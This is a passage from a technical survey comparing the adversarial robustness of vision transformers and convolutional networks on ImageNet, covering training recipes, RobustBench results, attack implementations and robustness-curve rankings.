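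The standard DeiT recipe trains for 300 epochs, while a common ResNet recipe trains for 100. When Bai and colleagues extended ordinary training from 100 to 300 epochs, using DeiT's default recipe for both networks, clean accuracy rose by 3.1 points for DeiT-S and 1.2 for ResNet-50. Training each network on its usual schedule favours the transformer, but stopping both at 100 epochs may put it at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues did not report adversarial training for 300 epochs, so the effect of longer training on robust accuracy at 4/255 remained unknown.

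The clearest evidence on augmentation comes from a different threat model, in which the attacker pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet with CutMix, its accuracy rose to 49.1%, which closed the gap without attention, and adding RandAug raised it to 52.4%. Strong augmentation did not help the ResNet against l-infinity attacks at 4/255, so it cannot explain the whole difference there.

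Early studies usually compared transformers that used GELU, a smooth activation function, with ResNets that used ReLU. In the adversarial training experiment, this difference accounted for the entire gap in robustness. It may have mattered less in the comparisons of normally trained networks, where nobody had tested its effect separately.

Researchers had developed and tuned most standard attacks on convolutional networks. Square Attack, for example, makes square-shaped changes to an image, which suit convolutional filters. Adversarial examples made on a convolutional network also transfer poorly to transformers. For networks pre-trained on JFT-300M, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that examples made with PGD on a ResNet lowered a ViT's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A tester who relied on such examples would wrongly conclude that the ViT was almost perfectly robust.

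This explains less of the white-box results, because PGD can follow the gradients of either family. Mahmood and colleagues found no sign that attention layers masked gradients. Shao and colleagues checked whether their attack had stopped too early, and found that the loss of ViT-S/16 levelled off at a much lower value than that of ResNet-18. At very small budgets, some ViTs were probably more robust than the convolutional networks in these tests, but the tests could not show that attention was the cause.

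### What counts as a fair comparison?

Shao and colleagues defended using networks that their developers had tuned separately, arguing that a shared training recipe may suit one family better than the other. Bai and colleagues' experience supports this point. When they swapped recipes, each network did worse, or failed to train, with most of the other's settings.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also criticised the matched recipe. Cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation and regularisation made it perform well below its best, so the result was of limited use for choosing between the best available models. They kept each family's standard recipe but compared only networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

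They also questioned parameter counts as a measure of size. Two versions of ViT-L each have about 305 million parameters, but the one with smaller patches needs about four times as much computation per image. Image preparation can also distort a comparison. Changing only how they resized and cropped the test photographs raised one large convolutional network's clean accuracy from 78.16% to 84.49%.

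Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between transformers and recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. They measured performance on unusual images, the reliability of the networks' confidence, and reliance on backgrounds and textures, but did not test l-infinity attacks. Their results support the case for comparing strong, similarly pre-trained networks but are not a second confirmation of the tie at 4/255.

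Training both architectures with the same recipe comes closer to measuring the effect of the architecture, while tuning a recipe for each shows which complete system works better. By 2022, the evidence gave no good reason to expect a transformer to be more robust at 4/255 just because it was a transformer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) likewise attributes many of the early claims to comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Later training recipes changed the figures for both families and raised the best robust accuracies on RobustBench from the 35.5% in this comparison to nearly 60%.

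## How do the two families compare under modern adversarial training?

Between 2020 and 2024, the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's ImageNet table rose from 38.14% to 59.68%. A transformer has led the table since 2022, but the best convolutional network is only about one point behind. Much of the rise came from better training. For example, two groups trained the same transformer architecture and got robust accuracies 18 points apart.

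### The record since 2019

Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255. Croce and colleagues list these steps:

| Year | Model | Type | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | convolutional | 29.22% | – |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | convolutional | 38.14% | wider network |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | transformer | 47.60% | lighter augmentation, more weight decay |
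| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 58.48% | 300 epochs with heavy augmentation |
| 2023 | Swin-L | transformer | 59.56% | same study as ConvNeXt-L |
| 2024 | Swin-L | transformer | 59.68% | masked-image pre-training |

*Fast is better than free* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) used a single-step attack to make adversarial training faster. Its ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 26.24%, three points below the 2019 network. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) reached 34.96% with the same architecture, 8.7 points higher than Wong and colleagues. Salman and colleagues' WideResNet-50-2 has nearly three times as many parameters as their ResNet-50 but added only another 3.2 points.

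RobustBench's table omits a ViT-B described in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), which was trained from scratch with a two-step attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) list its robust accuracy as 53.50% after 300 epochs, almost six points above XCiT-L12. They could not test it themselves because the model was unavailable.

### Lighter augmentation

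Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) that the usual recipe for training transformers works badly with adversarial examples. They studied XCiT-S12, a small transformer whose attention layers relate feature channels instead of image patches. After ordinary training, it has 82.0% clean accuracy, six points more than a ResNet-50. But when they trained it adversarially with the usual recipe, its robust accuracy was 28.70%, compared with 35.5% for the ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues.

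To find out why, they trained 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes, which takes much less computation than using the full dataset. They tried all 16 combinations of four strong augmentations: MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. A very small XCiT had 35.4% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss when trained with all four augmentations and 39.2% when trained with none. Its clean accuracy was also ten points higher without them.

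They then applied the changes one at a time to XCiT-S12 on full ImageNet:

| Training recipe | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| … with the attack budget growing to 4/255 over ten epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| … and only basic augmentation, such as cropping and flipping | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| … and ten times as much weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, which limits overfitting. Dropping the strong augmentation gave 9.4 of the 13.1 points. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes already make the training images hard enough, so strong augmentation uses up the network's capacity without a matching benefit. They also found that the weak attacks used in training succeeded more often against a network trained with the light recipe, so that network learned from more effective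 adversarial examples.

The same light recipe raised the transformer DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%. Bai and colleagues had found DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 tied at 35.5%, so the tie depended on how they had trained DeiT-S. But the recipe helped the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T even more. ConvNeXt-T failed to train with the usual recipe and reached 44.44% with the light one, ahead of both DeiT-S and XCiT-S12.

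A larger network also needed a stronger attack in training. When trained with single-step adversarial examples, XCiT-L12 reached 43.78% robust accuracy, less than the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The problem did not show up under ten-step PGD, where XCiT-L12 led by 52.22% to 51.50%, but it did under APGD on cross-entropy, where XCiT-L12 trailed by 46.14% to 47.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues retrained XCiT-L12 with two attack steps, and that version has the 47.60% robust accuracy listed on RobustBench.

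### A trained starting point and a convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues made two further changes. The first was to start adversarial training from a network already trained normally on ImageNet, instead of from random weights. Such a network has almost no robustness, but it already recognises the objects, which makes the early epochs easier.

They also replaced the network's first layer with a convolutional stem. A ViT normally converts each 16 × 16 patch in a single linear step, while the stem uses four small convolutional layers that each halve the image's height and width. ConvNeXt normally starts with 4 × 4 patches, so its stem needs only two such layers. Neither stem changes the number of parameters much.

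The next table adds the training changes one at a time, from left to right. The first three columns of results are for 50 epochs of adversarial training with a two-step attack.

| Network | Random start | Trained start | … and heavy augmentation | … and 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
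| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

Starting adversarial training from a network that had already undergone ordinary training added between 4.5 and 9.9 points. The ordinary training used the same ImageNet photographs, so it required no extra data. Starting from a network pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did not help further.

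Heavy augmentation added about five points for the two ConvNeXt-T networks. This seems to contradict Debenedetti and colleagues' results, but their networks started from random weights, and Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from a random start. Heavy augmentation made almost no difference for the ViTs within 50 epochs, and Singh and colleagues expected them to need longer training to benefit. Extending training to 300 epochs added about four or five points for the ViTs and two for the ConvNeXt-T networks.

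The stem's effect is harder to judge from the table. When training started from random weights, the new stem added 2.6 points for ViT-S and 0.5 for ConvNeXt-T. When it started from pretrained weights, the stem added 5.2 points for ViT-S. However, no pretrained networks with the new stem existed, so Singh and colleagues added an untrained stem to existing weights and gave the whole network another 100 epochs of ordinary training. Some of the larger gain may come from that extra training.

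They also found that their two-step attack explained little of the improvement over work that used a single step, such as that of Debenedetti and colleagues. After 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-T with the stem had 46.4% robust accuracy with one attack step and 47.5% with two. After 300 epochs, a third step added 0.7 points.

### Long schedules with heavy augmentation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained the ARES models, including the Swin-L that is now second on RobustBench. Their basic recipe for transformers and ConvNeXts has 300 epochs, a three-step attack and heavy augmentation. They tested its ingredients on Swin-S, using 1,000 photographs:

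| Recipe for Swin-S | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| No extra ingredients | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| … with RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| … and MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| … and label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| … and weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights as the final model. MixUp accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. Each of the other steps accounts for ten images or fewer, too few to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

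Setting weight decay to 0.1 lowered the robust accuracy of the version with label smoothing from 55.4% to 53.7%, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had gained three points by raising weight decay to 0.5. Both results may be right, because weight decay and heavy augmentation both limit overfitting, so a network trained with heavy augmentation may not need much weight decay. An ingredient's effect in one training recipe is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another.

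Liu and colleagues also tried starting from networks that others had pre-trained in the ordinary way. A Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k reached a final robust accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for one trained from scratch, but after 100 epochs it was already about as robust as the network trained from scratch was at the end of its training. Starting a ViT-B from the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

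### Masked-image pre-training

The current leader on RobustBench uses a different kind of pre-training, introduced by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*. In masked-image modelling, a network sees part of a photograph and has to reconstruct the rest, so it needs no labels. MIMIR hides 75% of the patches and adds adversarial changes to the visible ones. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into an internal representation z. A second part, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original, unaltered photograph from z. The attacker picks the changes δ that make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and the network then learns to minimise

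loss = MSE(x, x̂) + λ · I(x + δ, z)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, MSE is its average squared error, and I is mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about the altered image. The second term pushes the encoder to discard information, which should include the attacker's changes. The first term keeps it from discarding too much, because the decoder still has to rebuild the photograph. After pre-training, Xu and colleagues replace the decoder with a classification layer and fine-tune the network.

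Xu and colleagues report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy across three datasets. The evidence from RobustBench is weaker. MIMIR's Swin-L leads the ARES Swin-L by six images, and its Swin-B trails the ARES Swin-B by 13, both within sampling error. The recipes may also differ in other ways, so even larger gaps would not isolate the effect of masked pre-training.

Earlier results with masked-image pre-training were no more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B starting from weights pre-trained with SimMIM, a masked-image method without adversarial changes, and got 55.9%, compared with 57.3% from scratch. Xu and colleagues themselves describe the benefits of pre-training for adversarial robustness as inconsistent and poorly understood.

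### The same transformer, 18 points apart

RobustBench lists a Swin-B from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) at 38.30% robust accuracy and the ARES Swin-B at 56.16%. The two networks have the same basic architecture, but the second correctly classifies 893 more of the 5,000 photographs under attack. Their clean accuracies differ by only 1.5 points (74.66% and 76.16%).

The most obvious difference is the length of training. To save time, the first network was trained adversarially for only ten epochs, with a five-step attack. The ARES recipe uses 300 epochs and a three-step attack. The first network therefore had about 60 forward and backward passes per training image and the second about 1,200, counting both attack steps and weight updates. Augmentation may also have contributed to the 18-point difference, so it can't be attributed to training time alone.

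In the 2022 study's own tests, its new training method for transformers raised Swin-B from 37.91% to 38.61% and ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62%. The ViT-B gain is large, but that network was far from fully trained. Other recipes have since taken ViT-B past 50% without the method, so the method's value in a long training run remains unclear.

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a third Swin-B, with 47.42%, about halfway between the other two. The paper gives heavy augmentation as the default for transformers, but Debenedetti and colleagues, who had exchanged emails with the developers, wrote that this model was trained without it. If they are right, the model was trained for as many epochs as the ARES Swin-B, and augmentation is a likely reason for much of the nine-point difference between the two.

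Comparing models that were trained differently reveals little about architecture. The ARES project's ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, is more than 17 points ahead of the ten-epoch Swin-B, a transformer, but the ARES Swin-B is 18 points ahead of the 2020 WideResNet-50-2, another convolutional network.

### Comparisons within one recipe

A fairer comparison uses networks of similar size from a single study. The following pairs all have results on 5,000 photographs.

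| Study | Convolutional network | Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T, 44.44% | XCiT-S12, 41.78% | convolutional +2.66 points (133 images) |
| Singh and colleagues, small | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, 49.46% | ViT-S + ConvStem, 48.08% | convolutional +1.38 points (69 images) |
| Singh and colleagues, base | ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem, 56.14% | ViT-B + ConvStem, 54.66% | convolutional +1.48 points (74 images) |
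| Liu and colleagues, base | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | Swin-B, 56.16% | transformer +0.34 points (17 images) |
| Liu and colleagues, large | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | Swin-L, 59.56% | transformer +1.08 points (54 images) |

The 17-image gap is well within sampling error, and the 54-image gap is borderline. The gaps Singh and colleagues found are more likely to reflect a real difference between the networks they tested. But each figure comes from a single trained network, and retraining it could shift the result by an unknown amount.

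ConvNeXt is slightly less robust than Swin but more robust than ViT and XCiT, so the comparison between the families depends on which transformer is used. When Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 photographs, robust accuracy was 57.3% for Swin-B, 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 49.7% for ViT-B. Swin-B was therefore much closer to ConvNeXt-B than to the other transformer. Swin and ConvNeXt both work in stages, each on a coarser grid than the last, while a ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout.

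Singh and colleagues also tested an isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the layout of a ViT, with one grid of patches and a series of identical blocks, but uses convolutions instead of attention. It is almost the same size as ViT-S, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of attention from that of the layout. After the full recipe, robust accuracy was 44.2% for the isotropic ConvNeXt and 44.0% for ViT-S, so replacing attention with convolution made little difference. With the convolutional stem, ViT-S was 2.2 points ahead, which suggests that attention may help somewhat once the first layer is better.

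ConvNeXt-T, which works in stages, had 48.6% robust accuracy, 4.4 points more than its isotropic relative, although both are convolutional. They also differ in size, with 28.6 million parameters for ConvNeXt-T and 22.3 million for the isotropic version, but need about the same computation per image. In these experiments, the choice between the two convolutional designs mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention.

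The training recipe can even change which network wins, so a study that used only one recipe could have found a clear lead for either. With convolutional stems and randomly initialised weights, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 3.2 points. When training started from already trained weights, ViT-S led by 2.1. Heavy augmentation then gave ConvNeXt-T a 3.5-point lead, which longer training reduced to 1.4.

Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. The claim holds for their ResNets, the best of which scored 46.7% on the 1,000 photographs. However, they trained the ResNets differently, for 95 epochs and with another optimiser, because some newer training methods did not suit them. Reznik and colleagues, who used the ARES ResNet-101 in their comparison with people, also note that it had shorter training than the ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L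 and Swin-L. The ConvNeXts are convolutional too, but they shared the transformers' recipe and nearly matched Swin, so convolution alone cannot explain the ResNets' low scores.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar view later in the paper. They credit modern design features shared by Swin and ConvNeXt, such as cutting the input into patches and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not test these features separately, and Singh and colleagues' results are evidence against crediting the patches. Replacing the patches with a convolutional stem raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points in every pair of networks that had the full recipe.

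Singh and colleagues concluded that neither ViT nor ConvNeXt was a clear winner, partly because their ViTs did better against types of attack that were not used in training. Under l-infinity attacks at 4/255, the best-matched modern networks differ in robust accuracy by only a third of a point to 1.5 points, and which family leads varies, so the gap is too small to justify choosing a network by its family.

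### Convolutional design and gradient penalties

In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues looked for design rules that make convolutional networks more robust. Their RaWideResNet-101-2 has 48.94% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 10.8 points more than the WideResNet-50-2 of 2020. It is also deeper, so the design rules may not account for the whole gain. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem scores half a point higher than RaWideResNet-101-2 with 28.6 million parameters, less than half as many as the WideResNet-50-2.

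*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) penalises large gradients on unaltered photographs instead of training on adversarial examples. The reason this can work is that, if the loss is close to a straight line within the budget, the worst an attacker can do is

max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σ_j | ∂L/∂x_j |

A network with small slopes therefore has a small worst-case loss, and it can be trained without running an attack at every step. The approximation fails if the loss curves sharply between the photograph and the edge of the ball. Qin and colleagues measured this curvature with γ.

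| Network | Clean, adversarial training (ARES) | Clean, gradient penalty | Robust, adversarial training (ARES) | Robust, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 77.76% | 56.16% | 51.56% |
| Swin-L | 78.92% | 79.36% | 59.56% | 53.82% |

On both networks, the penalty reaches more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. An adaptive attack by an independent group would be especially useful because the penalty shrinks the gradients that most attacks rely on.

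### Training at scale

The highest scores at 4/255 come from outside the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter transformer, whereas the largest adversarially trained ImageNet models before then had about 200 million parameters. They were testing whether adversarial training improves with more data and larger networks, as ordinary training does. They trained on up to a billion captioned web images from the DataComp-1B collection.

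Running the usual kind of adversarial training on that many images would take far too much computation, so they split the work in two. A long first stage uses small images and a weak attack. A short second stage uses full-size images and a stronger attack. They tested the idea on a ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet data, measuring accuracy under 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Images in the first stage | Relative computation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
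|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 × 224 | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 112 × 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One large block kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images reduced computation by three quarters and accuracy under attack by two points. Without the second stage, the network trained on small images reached only 39.3% accuracy under attack. The strength of the attack used in training mattered only in the second stage. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%, but using only one step in the second stage lowered accuracy to 50.6%.

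Because web images have captions instead of ImageNet labels, Wang and colleagues used the text encoder from a CLIP-style model, with its weights fixed, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They trained the image network so that its output for an altered image would match that image's own caption better than the other captions in the batch. Liu and colleagues had used CLIP differently, starting from its image encoder, and that approach failed.

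According to their model page, Wang and colleagues trained each of their two released networks on 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, counting repeats, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. A 300-epoch run on ImageNet processes about 384 million images at 224 × 224. Their schedule therefore processes more than 13 times as many images but only about twice as many pixels.

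ViT-g has 71.0% robust accuracy, and the smaller ViT-H has 69.8%. Both have 83.9% clean accuracy, about five points more than the ARES Swin-L. ViT-g's lead of more than 11 points over the Swin-L in robust accuracy is far too large to be sampling error, but the data, network size and image size all changed at once, so any of them could have contributed.

In experiments on smaller networks by Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, pre-training on ImageNet-21k hardly changed final robustness, but that pre-training contained no adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attacked the images in both training stages, so the network could learn robustness from the extra data. Image size probably mattered less. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side, the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with a stem rose by 1.2 points, even though the attacker had about 30%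 more values to change.

Wang and colleagues published the weights of both networks, but neither appears in the RobustBench table.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reported a slightly higher figure of 71.54%. They enlarged the training set with artificial images, which had previously brought only limited gains on ImageNet. As they scaled up, the training loss fluctuated and the network overfitted to the adversarial examples, so they changed the training strategy to reduce both problems. Their result is also missing from the RobustBench table. Its lead over ViT-g is 0.54 points, less than one standard error on 5,000 photographs.

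The jump to 71% does not settle which family is more robust. Both networks that Wang and colleagues released are ViTs, a design that did clearly worse than Swin and ConvNeXt in the 1,000-photograph tests by Liu and colleagues. With enough data and parameters, a plain ViT overtook every Swin and ConvNeXt on the leaderboard. A convolutional network trained at the same scale might gain as much.

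## Would another attack or budget change the ranking?

A different attack can reverse the order of two models on the same images. Reznik and colleagues list results for 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on their sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255. Under PGD, the WideResNet-50-2 trained with data filtering is more accurate than the transformer XCiT-S12, at 48.4% against 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, XCiT-S12 is ahead, with 43.1% against 42.4%.

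| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (data filtering) | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 points |
| ARES ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| Swin-L (natural input gradients) | 58.9% | 55.5% | 3.4 points |
| MIMIR Swin-L | 64.4% | 61.4% | 3.0 points |
| XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 points |
| ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 56.1% | 53.6% | 2.5 points |
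| ARES Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 points |

The average drop over all 21 models is 2.9 points. If every model lost that much, PGD would overstate every score but still rank the models correctly. Two models change places when the one ahead under PGD loses more points than the other and the difference exceeds its lead. The WideResNet led XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD but lost 3.1 points more, so it ended up 0.7 points behind.

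AutoAttack lowered the WideResNet's score by 60 images and XCiT-S12's by 29. The difference of 31 images is about three times its standard error, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain it. XCiT-S12 ends up seven images ahead, which is well within sampling error, but it also leads by 59 on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

The size of a model's drop is hard to predict. ConvNeXt-T lost twice as much as ConvNeXt-S, a larger network from the same study, so a correction calculated from one model may be wrong for a similar one. Still, the overall order hardly changes. Across 17 of the models, Reznik and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.994 between the two attacks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. First place does change. MIMIR Swin-L leads ARES Swin-L by five images under PGD but trails it under AutoAttack.

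### Robustness curves

The budget is a second choice that can affect the ranking. If d_i is the size of the smallest successful change that a minimum-norm attack such as FAB finds for image i, with d_i = 0 when the model gets the unaltered image wrong, robust accuracy at any budget is

ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ d_i > ε ]

Plotting ρ against ε gives a robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy and falls to zero at the largest distance. A measured curve is an upper bound on the true one, as is any accuracy measured under attack.

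Suppose two models have these distances on ten images, in brightness levels:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

Counting the images whose distance exceeds each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
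|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Model A is 20 points better at 4/255 and 20 points worse at 6/255. The curves cross at 5/255, where four of model A's images fail at once.

RobustBench's table shows that some real curves cross, because clean accuracy is the curve's value at a budget of zero. If one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher robust accuracy at 4/255, their curves must cross somewhere between those two budgets. This is true of seven of the 45 pairs among the top ten ImageNet models. MIMIR Swin-L ranks first at 4/255 but fifth in clean accuracy.

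A single budget can also be too large to distinguish some models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many kinds of image classifier, used the single-step FGSM attack and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy. A smaller budget would have solved that problem without relying on weaker attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs AutoAttack at several budgets, from 1/255 and 2/255 up to 4/255 and 8/255.

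### Different versions of the same attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used robustness curves to compare attacks instead of models. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original developers' code. Their ImageNet tests used 5,000 images and four RobustBench networks, three of them adversarially trained. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

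APGD works at a fixed budget, so finding the smallest budget at which it succeeds required a search. The search starts at 1/255, or one brightness level, and doubles the budget until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the remaining range. If the smallest successful budget were 5.3 levels, the attack would fail at 1, 2 and 4 and succeed at 8. The search would then try 6, 5, 5.5 and so on, and after ten runs in total it would narrow the range to between 5.25 and 5.3125.

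Each attack's score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, compares the area under its curve with the area under the best curve. They get the best curve by taking the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image:

optimality = ( ρ(0) · ε_0 − area for this attack ) / ( ρ(0) · ε_0 − area for the best curve )

Here ε_0 is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. For model B in the example above, ρ(0) is 0.7, ε_0 is 12 and the best area is 5.0. An attack that overestimated every distance by 10% would score about 89%.

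On ImageNet under l-infinity attacks, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97%, while the original code scored only 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. The different losses may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 97.5% in the original code and 77.5% in another library, ART. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes before the search reached smaller budgets. The low score is therefore partly due to that limit, and ART's version might do much better in an ordinary test at 4/255.

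Some of the attack code had errors. One attack crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image, and another failed on batches that contained a particular label. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. A ranking should also use the same code and settings for every model.

Good implementations of different attacks gave similar results. On ImageNet, targeted APGD scored 99.2%, a primal-dual attack called PDPGD scored 98.2%, and the basic iterative method, a simple 2016 attack related to PGD, scored 98%. The robust ImageNet networks in this test had no unusual components, so the results don't show how well these attacks work against gradient masking.

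### Adversarial Frontiers

No single attack scored 100%, which suggests combining several. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that measure a model's whole curve within a set number of passes. Their l-infinity ensembles draw on three attacks:

- FMN, which shrinks the allowed change after a success and enlarges it after a failure
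- PDPGD, which adjusts the balance between causing an error and keeping the change small
- APGD_min, their new version of APGD, which adjusts its budget as it runs and can use either cross-entropy or the DLR loss.

A greedy procedure sets the number of passes for each attack. At every step, it adds the passes that raise average optimality the most relative to the computation they require. Scionis and colleagues ran this procedure on 17 networks and tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others, with five ImageNet networks in each group. The largest l-infinity ensemble uses 12,000 passes per image: 1,000 for FMN, 3,500 for PDPGD and 7,500 for APGD_min. Smaller ensembles use 4,000 and 8,000.

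They tested ten ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs each. The table uses their labels to distinguish networks from the same study. "Curve score" is their measure of robustness across all budgets.

| Network | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Ensemble, 4/255 | AutoAttack passes per image | Curve score | Rank at 4/255 | Rank by curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with gradient penalty (I3) | 53.9% | 54.1% | 5,347 | 75.0 | 1 | 4 |
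| Singh and colleagues (I9) | 53.8% | 54.0% | 5,320 | 83.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Singh and colleagues (I10) | 53.0% | 53.1% | 5,244 | 82.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Singh and colleagues (I4) | 51.3% | 51.3% | 5,077 | 79.5 | 4 | 3 |
| XCiT (I2) | 46.0% | 46.1% | 4,574 | 65.9 | 5 | 6 |
| WideResNet-50-2, data filtering (I1) | 45.2% | 45.3% | 4,496 | 74.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Salman and colleagues (I8) | 39.1% | 39.6% | 3,904 | 61.9 | 7 | 7 |
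| ResNet-50 from 2019 (I6) | 32.2% | 33.1% | 3,244 | 50.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Salman and colleagues (I7) | 29.5% | 29.7% | 2,961 | 44.6 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet-50, fast training (I5) | 27.7% | 27.2% | 2,794 | 43.7 | 10 | 10 |

At 4/255, the ensemble and AutoAttack put all ten networks in the same order. The ensemble was slightly weaker overall, though it matched AutoAttack on one network and beat it on another. Scionis and colleagues note that they had tuned the ensemble for whole curves, not for this budget. Another possible reason is that it uses only 100 of its 12,000 passes on targeted attacks, while AutoAttack's most reliable component is targeted.

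Over the whole curve, the ensemble had higher optimality than AutoAttack on eight of the ten networks. That comparison is less exact because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines.

**Ranking by the whole curve.** The area under a robustness curve equals the model's average distance, which in the earlier example is 4.6 brightness levels for model A and 5.0 for model B. Scionis and colleagues divide this area by that of a hypothetical best model, whose distance on each image is the largest that any tested model reached. If only A and B were tested, this best model would average 5.9, so A would score 78% and B 85%. B would rank first, even though it is 20 points worse at 4/255.

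The Swin with a gradient penalty falls from first to fourth under this ranking. It is 8.7 points ahead of the WideResNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, but their curves cross at a larger budget and their curve scores are less than one point apart. A possible explanation is that its training penalises gradients only on unaltered photographs, so its robustness may fall faster as the perturbations grow.

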